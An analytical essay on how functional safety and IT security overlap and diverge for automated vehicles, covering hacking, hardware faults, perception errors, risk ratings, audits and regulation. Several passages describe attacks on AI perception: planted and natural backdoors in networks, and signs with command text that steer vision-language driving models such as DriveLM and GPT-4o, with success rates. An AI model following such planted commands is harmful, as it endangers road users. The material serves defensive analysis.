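An intruder who can send commands to the brakes doesn't need to deceive the cameras. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Rain can't produce forged commands, and training a perception system on difficult images would not have prevented the attack.

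Cryptographic authentication is the main defence against forged data. Before sending an update, the manufacturer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The car recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If anyone has changed even one bit of the file, the fingerprints differ and the car rejects the update. This works as long as nobody steals the secret key.

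Engineers have long added checksums to the messages between a car's computers to detect electrical interference. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions, but an intruder can change a message and calculate a new checksum to match. A message authentication code is fast enough for these messages and works like a checksum that requires a secret key. With a 64-bit code, an intruder without the key has about a one in 18 quintillion chance of guessing the right value. A counter in each message also lets the receiver reject a genuine "brake" command that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

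Here a defence against attackers also covers accidents, because interference that changes a message will almost certainly make the authentication code wrong. The reverse doesn't hold, because the checksum catches interference but not an intruder. The worst case and the average case are related in the same way, and this time the perturbation set is complete because it contains every possible change to the message.

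Authentication only shows that a message comes from the right sender and has not changed on the way. An authenticated camera image can still show fog. A manufacturer can also unknowingly sign an update that contains a backdoor, and every car will accept it.

### Faults without an attacker

Computer chips sometimes fail for physical reasons, such as a solder joint cracking after years of vibration or cosmic radiation flipping a bit in memory. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have about three such failures a year.

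A common safeguard is to run the same calculation on two processor cores and compare the results. If radiation disturbs one core, the results differ and the car can switch to its fallback. This doesn't detect malicious software, because both cores run the same program and get the same harmful result. A signature check can stop the malicious program from being installed, but it doesn't prevent errors when a genuine program runs on a damaged chip.

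Safety and security protection overlap when an attacker with access to the hardware deliberately causes a fault, for example by briefly disturbing the power supply. Comparing the outputs of two cores can then expose the attack, provided the disturbance doesn't affect both in the same way.

Sensors also get worse with age. If a lidar's laser loses 20% of its power, its maximum range for detecting a large object in clear air falls by about 11%, for example from 200 to 179 metres. The data still come from the right sensor and carry a valid authentication code. Only a self-test, a comparison with other sensors or regular maintenance will reveal the loss.

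Errors in genuine software can affect a whole fleet. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other as a tow truck pulled it backwards and at an angle. The situation was rare but real, and the cars detected the pickup, but Waymo later explained that its software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly. Any signature check would have approved the software, because it was exactly what Waymo had intended to install.

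Some security measures could make such situations harder to handle. A car that ignored handwritten signs would be safer from pranksters, but it might drive past a road worker trying to keep it away from a hole in the road. Burbano and colleagues point to videos in which automated cars already struggle with workers who direct traffic with signs.

### Accidental versions of attacks

One could reply that these attacks have accidental counterparts. People mislabel training pictures by mistake, and lorries and advertisements carry text that was never meant for a car's software. If accidents can have the same effects as attacks, safety and security overlap more than the examples suggest.

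The reply is only partly right about mislabelled data. Random mistakes are scattered over many pictures, so a network rarely learns from them to connect one pattern with one wrong answer. An attacker repeats the same pattern so that the network does learn this connection. He may not even need wrong labels. In the first experiments by Gao and colleagues, every picture with the checkerboard had its correct label, and the backdoor still worked every time. A careful label check that finds honest mistakes would therefore miss this attack.

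But networks can also learn misleading connections from data that nobody has manipulated. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 untampered models and found 315 "natural backdoors", caused mainly by the composition of the training data. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer for 94% of 50,000 test images.

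Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones that Tao and colleagues studied. Retraining the models removed the natural backdoors and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Developers therefore have a reason to look for such patterns even if they trust everyone who handled the data. The harm still depends largely on an attacker, because a patch as specific as the one in the image classifier is unlikely to appear on a road sign unless somebody has searched for it and put it there.

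The reply is stronger for text. In some European countries, lorries carry round stickers showing their own maximum speed, which a car may mistake for a speed limit. A vision-language model might similarly misunderstand an advertisement that says "Turn left now". Burbano and colleagues found that their phrases often worked on GPT-4o without any special design. Plain black-and-white signs telling DriveLM to go ahead succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 84% for fully designed ones. For the landing drone, the figures were 26% and 73%.

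These phrases were still meant as commands, so the results don't show how often ordinary advertising would mislead a car, but they suggest that the weakness is not limited to carefully designed attacks. A model that learns to distinguish text addressed to drivers from other text would be safer on any shopping street and would resist many crude attacks. An attacker could still imitate an official sign and place it at the junction where obeying it would do the most harm.

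The accidental counterpart of network intrusion is a damaged message or an incomplete download, and authentication detects both. But no accident resembles an intruder sending a series of valid commands at the worst possible moment.

The table sorts the causes by the discipline whose methods address them, counting both functional safety in the strict sense and SOTIF as safety.

| Covered by | Causes |
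|---|---|
| Both disciplines | Covered or blinded sensors; text mistaken for an instruction; data damaged in transmission; misleading patterns in training data |
| IT security only | Planted backdoors; forged commands and updates; stolen keys |
| Safety only | Random hardware faults; ageing sensors; wrong predictions by genuine software; rare but real road situations |

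## Risk assessment, testing and approval

A carmaker can't put the same effort into every possible cause of failure, such as planted backdoors or ageing lasers. Its engineers have to rate how serious each danger is, test the defences and present the results to an approval authority. They rate safety and security risks by separate procedures, which differ mainly in how they treat probability.

### One misread sign, rated twice

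ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and ISO/SAE 21434 requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A driverless taxi might mistake a stop sign for a priority sign and enter a junction without braking.

In a HARA, engineers combine this behaviour with a driving situation, here a junction with cross traffic, and give three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (practically never) to E4 (on almost every drive), and controllability from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (hardly anyone could prevent the accident). The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety measures must be. If no rating is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means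 A. Anything lower is QM, which requires no special measures.

A side collision can kill (S3), a city taxi may pass stop signs on almost every trip (E4), and nobody on board can brake (C3). The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. If the taxi came to such a junction only a few times a year, exposure would be E2 and the result ASIL B.

For a car that misreads a sign at a junction, exposure in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is how often the car comes to such a junction. Engineers assume the misreading and don't estimate how often it happens. How often snow covers signs matters under ISO 21448, when engineers look for triggering conditions and decide how much testing the car needs.

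A TARA starts with an asset, something worth protecting, such as the correct reading of the sign. Engineers describe a threat scenario (somebody puts a misleading sticker on the sign) and rate its impact. For injuries, they can use the severity classes of ISO 26262, so the two analyses still agree at this point. Then they work out how an attacker would proceed and rate how feasible the attack is.

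An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 contains a points scheme for this, in which more points mean a harder attack. The table applies the scheme to two attackers, with illustrative ratings.

| What the attacker needs | To design the sticker | To copy a published design |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Restricted information: 3 | Public information: 0 |
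| Access to the sign | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Computer and printer: 0 | Printer: 0 |
| Total | 14 | 1 |

A total of up to 13 points counts as high feasibility, and 14 to 19 as medium. Publishing the design can therefore immediately raise the rating from medium to high, even though the junction, the weather and the car have not changed. Exposure changes only when the car is used differently or in other places. Neither rating accounts for how many people want to cause a crash.

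The procedures also end differently. After a HARA, engineers write a safety goal, for example that the car must not enter a junction without giving way, and the ASIL applies to that goal. After a TARA, they decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

### A joint procedure

Pavlitska and colleagues combine the two analyses in six steps and apply them to camera perception in cars at level 3 or above. They start with a single system description for both analyses. They then list the functions and driving situations for the HARA, and the assets and security goals for the TARA. They identify hazards and threats in the third step, rate them in the fourth and fifth, and choose safety goals and countermeasures in the sixth.

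The table gives some of their security ratings for five limitations of neural networks.

| Limitation | Threat | Feasibility and reason | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | An unseen object makes the network fail | Medium: rare input | High |
| Poor robustness | A sticker makes a vehicle look like an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |
| Poor robustness | Someone adds manipulated images to the training data | High: easy injection | High |
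| Poor explainability | An attack causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium: traceability gap | Medium |
| Poor plausibility | A physically absurd object causes a wrong manoeuvre | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
| Poor efficiency | Perception results reach the planning stage late | Low: internal issue | Low |

The first rating relies on the input being rare, and that reason doesn't belong in a TARA. A car will seldom meet a rare object by chance, but an attacker can build one and put it on the road. The rating should depend on how much work the attacker needs to find an object that the car fails to detect. If he can test old furniture and odd trailers on a freely available detector, he may need an afternoon. If the car also uses lidar and the software is secret, he may need months, and "medium" could be correct.

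Raising the feasibility to high would not change the result here, because the risk is already high. But the reason matters when engineers revise the analysis. Suppose they learn from fleet data that an object appears on the road only once in 100 million kilometres. The danger of meeting it by chance is then smaller than they feared, but placing it on the road deliberately is as easy as before. Anyone who had recorded "rare input" as the reason might lower the security rating by mistake.

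Pavlitska and colleagues find that implausible outputs matter more for security than for safety, but this finding also depends on debatable assumptions. In the HARA, they rate the controllability of false obstacles as C2 because the driver may regain control. They rate that of adversarial inputs as C3 because a car at level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. In a driverless taxi, C3 would apply to both, and a false obstacle on a motorway could make the taxi stop in front of fast traffic.

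On the security side, they rate the attack's feasibility as low because monitoring would detect an absurd object. But they recommend plausibility checks as the countermeasure to this threat, so they seem to assume a defence that the car may not have yet. Without it, the attack would be easier. Correcting the two assumptions would raise both the safety and security ratings, and it isn't clear which would end up higher.

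The joint procedure also doesn't quite compare natural causes of error, such as snow, with deliberate ones, such as stickers. The HARA lists bad driving conditions under poor generalisation, but the hazard it lists under poor robustness is a misclassification caused by "crafted adversarial inputs". To test the equivalence claim, an engineer would have to rate the same weakness twice, once for each cause.

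Doing both analyses together can reveal a safety requirement that a security team working alone might miss, as the last row of the table shows. In their security analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues accept the risk of late perception results and only monitor it. In the HARA, however, they find that a late result can keep the car from braking in time, and they set the goal that information must always arrive before a safety-critical deadline.

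### What test kilometres can show

Engineers can support claims about natural disturbances with test drives. If a car covers n kilometres without a certain kind of accident, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per kilometre. To show that misread signs cause fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, they would need about 300 million kilometres without such a crash. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 50 kilometres a day would take 600 days to cover that distance.

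They can save time by testing difficult conditions more often than they occur. The overall error rate is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each w is the share of signs that cars pass in a certain condition and each p is the error rate in that condition. Suppose cars pass 1% of signs in snow and misread 2% of those, but only 0.01% of the others. They then misread about 3 signs in 10,000. Test drivers can spend half the winter in snow to measure the 2% and still use the real share of 1% in the calculation. If the manufacturer later sells the car in a region where cars pass 20% of signs in snow, the same measurements predict about 41 errors in 10,000.

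The calculation doesn't work for an adaptive attacker, because no measured w exists for his stickers. If 300 million test kilometres contain no such stickers, they don't show how the car reacts to one. Once the attacker has a design that works at nearly every junction, p is close to 1, and he decides where and how often to use it.

Security testers can report how much effort they spent on an attack instead of an error rate. For example, three specialists with full access to the network might work for six weeks without producing a sticker that makes the car run a stop sign. Their failure supports a rating of how feasible the attack is, although it doesn't prove that no such sticker exists. The result becomes outdated when better attack methods appear, even if the car and the roads stay the same. One successful sticker is enough to disprove a claim that the car resists such attacks, whereas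 one sign misread in the snow only slightly changes the estimated error rate.

Test kilometres are still useful to a security team for measuring how often an attack detector raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. This measurement requires a large, representative sample of such traffic.

### Detection scores and crashes

For both kinds of disturbance, testers have to decide what to measure. Many experiments count the objects that a network recognises, which costs less than driving a car but can be misleading. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked two networks that locate objects using stereo cameras. They found that how much an attack reduced detection precision was not closely linked to how much it reduced driving safety. The networks are old by now, but the same can happen with newer ones.

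Suppose two cars each approach 50 stop signs, and each car's camera takes 20 pictures per approach, or 1,000 pictures per car. The first car's detector misses the sign in 300 pictures scattered at random, so it scores only 70%. But its chance of missing a given sign in all 20 pictures is about 1 in 29 billion, and its chance of missing it in all of the first ten is about 1 in 170,000. The second car's detector misses the sign in just 20 pictures and scores 98%, but all 20 come from the same approach, so the car runs one of its 50 stop signs.

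Scattered misses may come from sensor noise. Fog tends to cause consecutive misses, and an attacker tries to do the same, as with the traffic cone that camera and lidar missed in every frame. It therefore makes sense for safety and security testers to use the same measure, namely whether the car stopped in time. Counting only crashes would overlook a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction, so testers also need to record broken traffic rules and how close the car came to other road users.

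### Fifty requirements for an audit

In Germany, BSI has tried to develop a common audit for both kinds of disturbance. BSI reports that it began in 2020 with a case study on how far testers can check the reliability of traffic sign recognition in different environmental conditions. In 2022 it worked with the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜVIT on a preparatory project, and published the final results that December as *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). "Here, testing standards cannot be developed on paper", said Silke Bargstädt-Franke of BSI in eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*.

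In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues use three examples to explain the 50 requirements that the project produced. They derived the requirements from existing safety and security standards and assigned recommendations for each ASIL, so an auditor can select the requirements that suit a particular system's risk. Some requirements call for measurements, and others for an inspection of documents and code.

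For a trial audit, the team compared ten functions and chose a traffic sign assistant, which shows the driver the current signs but doesn't control the car. Its safety relevance is low, but it needs little computing power and is easy to attack. The team rejected behaviour prediction, despite its high safety relevance, because attacks on it seemed unrealistic. Yet wrong predictions made two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix. A team looking only for safety problems might have chosen differently.

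The team trained a ResNet-18 network on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, without any deliberately altered images, and then applied requirement 7. This demands that performance stay within an "allowed worst-case error", which can concern weather or an attack. As an example, the team set a pass mark of more than 90% accuracy and tried both causes:

| Test | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated heavy rain | 79% | Failed |
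| PGD attack | 21% | Failed |

This is the most direct test so far of whether one piece of evidence can serve both disciplines. The requirement, network and pass mark were the same, but the two percentages mean different things. The rain result comes from 2,580 images, so if these are a random sample, the true figure for such simulated rain is probably within about 1.6 percentage points of 79%. The main doubt is whether real rain looks like the simulation, which Alagarswamy and colleagues recommend asking experts. They call heavy rain a worst case, but their figure is an average over many rainy images and doesn't guarantee performance on the worst one.

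The 21%, by contrast, is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The attack also had an unusually large perturbation budget of 0.3, which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255. It altered digital images, whereas Alagarswamy and colleagues consider tests with physical attacks more important.

Two other requirements apply whatever the cause of a disturbance. Under requirement 30, training and test data must be independent, so images from one recorded drive should not appear in both. The team inspected the data and the code and found no violation. Under requirement 33, developers must explain the network's decisions. The team used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, on 60 images of each kind of sign. The centre of the image mattered most, as it should, and the network passed. The same network failed in rain and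 under attack, so relying on the right part of the image did not make it robust.

The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to last until September 2024, according to B2B Cyber Security. It had two use cases, classifying traffic signs and detecting pedestrians. In its 2023 magazine, BSI describes tests in simulation, on hardware and on real test tracks. In the hardware tests, engineers connect real vehicle components to a simulated road, so they can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like. The partners tested both open-source systems and industrial products, in laboratories and on site in Koblenz and Friedrichshafen. Among other things, they examined whether and in which situations specially prepared signs and clothing could mislead the systems.

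BSI planned to turn the results into a technical guideline during 2024. On 20 January 2025, it submitted a document described as a "BSI Technical Guideline" to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated and connected vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the document under artificial intelligence, with a companion document, BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025).

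The planned guideline seems to have appeared roughly on schedule, since the title and date fit. The listing doesn't show whether this version is final or how much of it comes from AIMobilityAudit. BSI doesn't appear to have published final results of the track tests, so it remains unknown whether the prepared clothing fooled an industrial system outside the laboratory.

Vasilios Danos of TÜVIT said in BSI's magazine that even with a finished guideline, setting test parameters and interpreting the results would remain difficult, because somebody has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. The 90% in the trial audit was only an example.

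### What current rules require

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to a common technical standard, since it covers the poor robustness of neural networks whatever the cause. Pavlitska and colleagues list redundancy, robustness tests and data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) among its recommendations. They also cite the American standard ANSI/UL 4600, which mentions adversarial weaknesses and requires manufacturers to justify their safety claims rigorously. But they conclude that no existing standard fully covers the limitations of neural networks. Standards aren't binding unless a law or a contract makes them so.

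Binding rules come largely from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the European Union and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it, which is called type approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and to assess the risks of each vehicle type.

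UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. The car must recognise when environmental conditions shorten the range of its sensors and respond, for instance by slowing down. The regulation refers to No. 155 for protection against cyberattacks. The car therefore has to meet both sets of requirements, but its manufacturer supplies different evidence for each.

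This division leaves a gap for attacks that don't require breaking into the car's computers, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. Alagarswamy and colleagues write that No. 155 doesn't consider aspects specific to AI. BSI (2023) likewise said in conference slides that important automotive regulations largely lack AI-specific features. A manufacturer can include adversarial stickers in its risk assessment, but No. 155 contains no test for them.

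The newest UN rules for automated driving systems in general are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first is for countries that use type approval, and the second falls under a separate agreement that also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States. Preparatory UN guidelines from 2024 combine audits of the manufacturer, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale. This combination is suitable because none of these methods alone can provide evidence about both weather and attackers. Further changes are planned, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that a working group is to submit final drafts by January 2029.

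UN rules specific to AI in vehicles are further off. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*, the responsible group was still working on definitions and collecting use cases in January 2026. Canada's representative warned against assuming that regulation is mature enough.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a common goal for functional safety and IT security but lists natural and deliberate causes of failure separately. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One paragraph requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings, and mentions redundancy as a possible solution. The next requires resilience against people who try to exploit weaknesses, for example through manipulated training data or adversarial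 examples.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in type-approved vehicles. Steege (2024) explained that only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 of the Act apply to AI in products covered by certain sector laws, including EU vehicle approval law. The Act amends vehicle approval law so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write new technical rules for vehicles.

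How they will do this is still open. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expects special rules for the car industry. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has registered its interest with the German parliament. Its entry, *Themenvorschläge des TÜV Verbands zur KI-Regulierung beim automatisierten Fahren bei der Typprüfung* (2024), calls for the new approval rules to respect the sector's technical and regulatory peculiarities. Until such rules exist, a manufacturer can follow Article 15 voluntarily, but an approval authority can't simply use it as a checklist.

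### Fast updates and old evidence

Approval doesn't end the conflict between security and safety, because manufacturers keep changing the software. Suppose researchers publish the design of a sticker that makes one robotaxi model ignore stop signs. Security engineers would want to release a fix within days, since anyone can now print the sticker. The obvious fix is to retrain the neural network on pictures of it.

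Safety engineers have good reason to object to adversarial training. It often makes networks worse in fog, so the repaired taxi might resist the sticker but miss signs when it is foggy. Strictly speaking, the test kilometres apply only to the old network, and the fleet of 10,000 cars would need another 600 days to repeat them.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to deal with cyber threats within a reasonable time. Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires them to check whether an update affects functions that an authority has approved. If it does, they may need to have the approval extended before distributing the update.

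The operator can first restrict the taxis without changing the network. For example, it can instruct them to slow down and give way wherever the map contains a stop sign, regardless of what the camera detects. This works against the new sticker and helps when snow hides a sign. The restriction gives the engineers time to test, but if the map is out of date, the taxis may stop at junctions where workers have removed the sign.

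The engineers can then limit what they have to prove again. If an update changes only the network that classifies signs, the evidence for the brakes remains valid, but the evidence for the planning software remains valid only if the new network makes no more errors than the planning engineers assumed, and no new kinds of error.

To test an updated network, the manufacturer can run it in the cars without letting it control them and compare its outputs with the old network's. The fleet would collect 5 million kilometres in ten days. But if the update is due in July, that driving may include hardly any fog or snow, so the engineers also need recordings from the previous winter. Recordings can't show what would have happened if the car had braked at a different moment.

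The German research project ADSO worked on making such renewed evidence cheaper. Its final report, published by SafeTRANS, describes methods for monitoring neural networks on the road and recognising unusual input early. Based on four industrial examples, the report claims that the approach reduces the cost of safety evidence and shortens the time until a safe update reaches the cars, but this is the project's own assessment. Producing evidence faster also can't replace driving with a new network in conditions it has not yet encountered, such as fog.

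Safety and security engineers also disagree about what to do if an update goes wrong. Safety engineers want to return to the previous version because it has been proven on the road. Security engineers usually block the installation of old versions, because an attacker could use one to bring back a weakness that the update had removed. A manufacturer can resolve this by releasing the old network again as a new, signed version, together with the restriction at junctions. But it has to prepare for this before distributing the update, so the two groups of engineers need to plan it together.

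### Joint teams and separate proofs

A joint team makes sense because each discipline needs the other's results. Security engineers need the severity ratings from the HARA to judge what an attack could cause. Safety engineers collect evidence about the software and rely on nobody having tampered with it. Both need the same simulator, test track and driving records. A joint team is also more likely to notice when fixing one problem makes the other worse, as with the sticker and the fog.

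The team should still make two claims and prove them separately. The first might be that the car misses fewer than 1 stop sign in 100,000 under the conditions it was designed for, with 95% confidence. The second might be that specialists with full knowledge of the software couldn't make the car run a stop sign within six weeks. Statisticians can check the first claim, and other attackers can try to refute the second.

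Separate proofs of safety and security cost more than a single proof, though the team can save much of the extra cost by sharing equipment and test drives. Both proofs may also overlook an attack that works only in bad weather, so the team has to test for such combinations specifically. It can let the testers who play the attackers choose the weather as well as the sticker, within the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive. These tests belong to the security proof, because somebody is choosing the combination. Safety engineers can use any failure the tests reveal, but not the failure rate, since the testers picked the worst cases.

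An approval authority still has to make a single decision about the car, and it can require the car to pass both parts, so that a good result in one cannot make up for a poor result in the other. If an auditor averaged 99.9% accuracy in rain with 81% under attack, the car would pass the 90% mark from the German trial, even though an attacker could still choose from the 19% of signs it misread.
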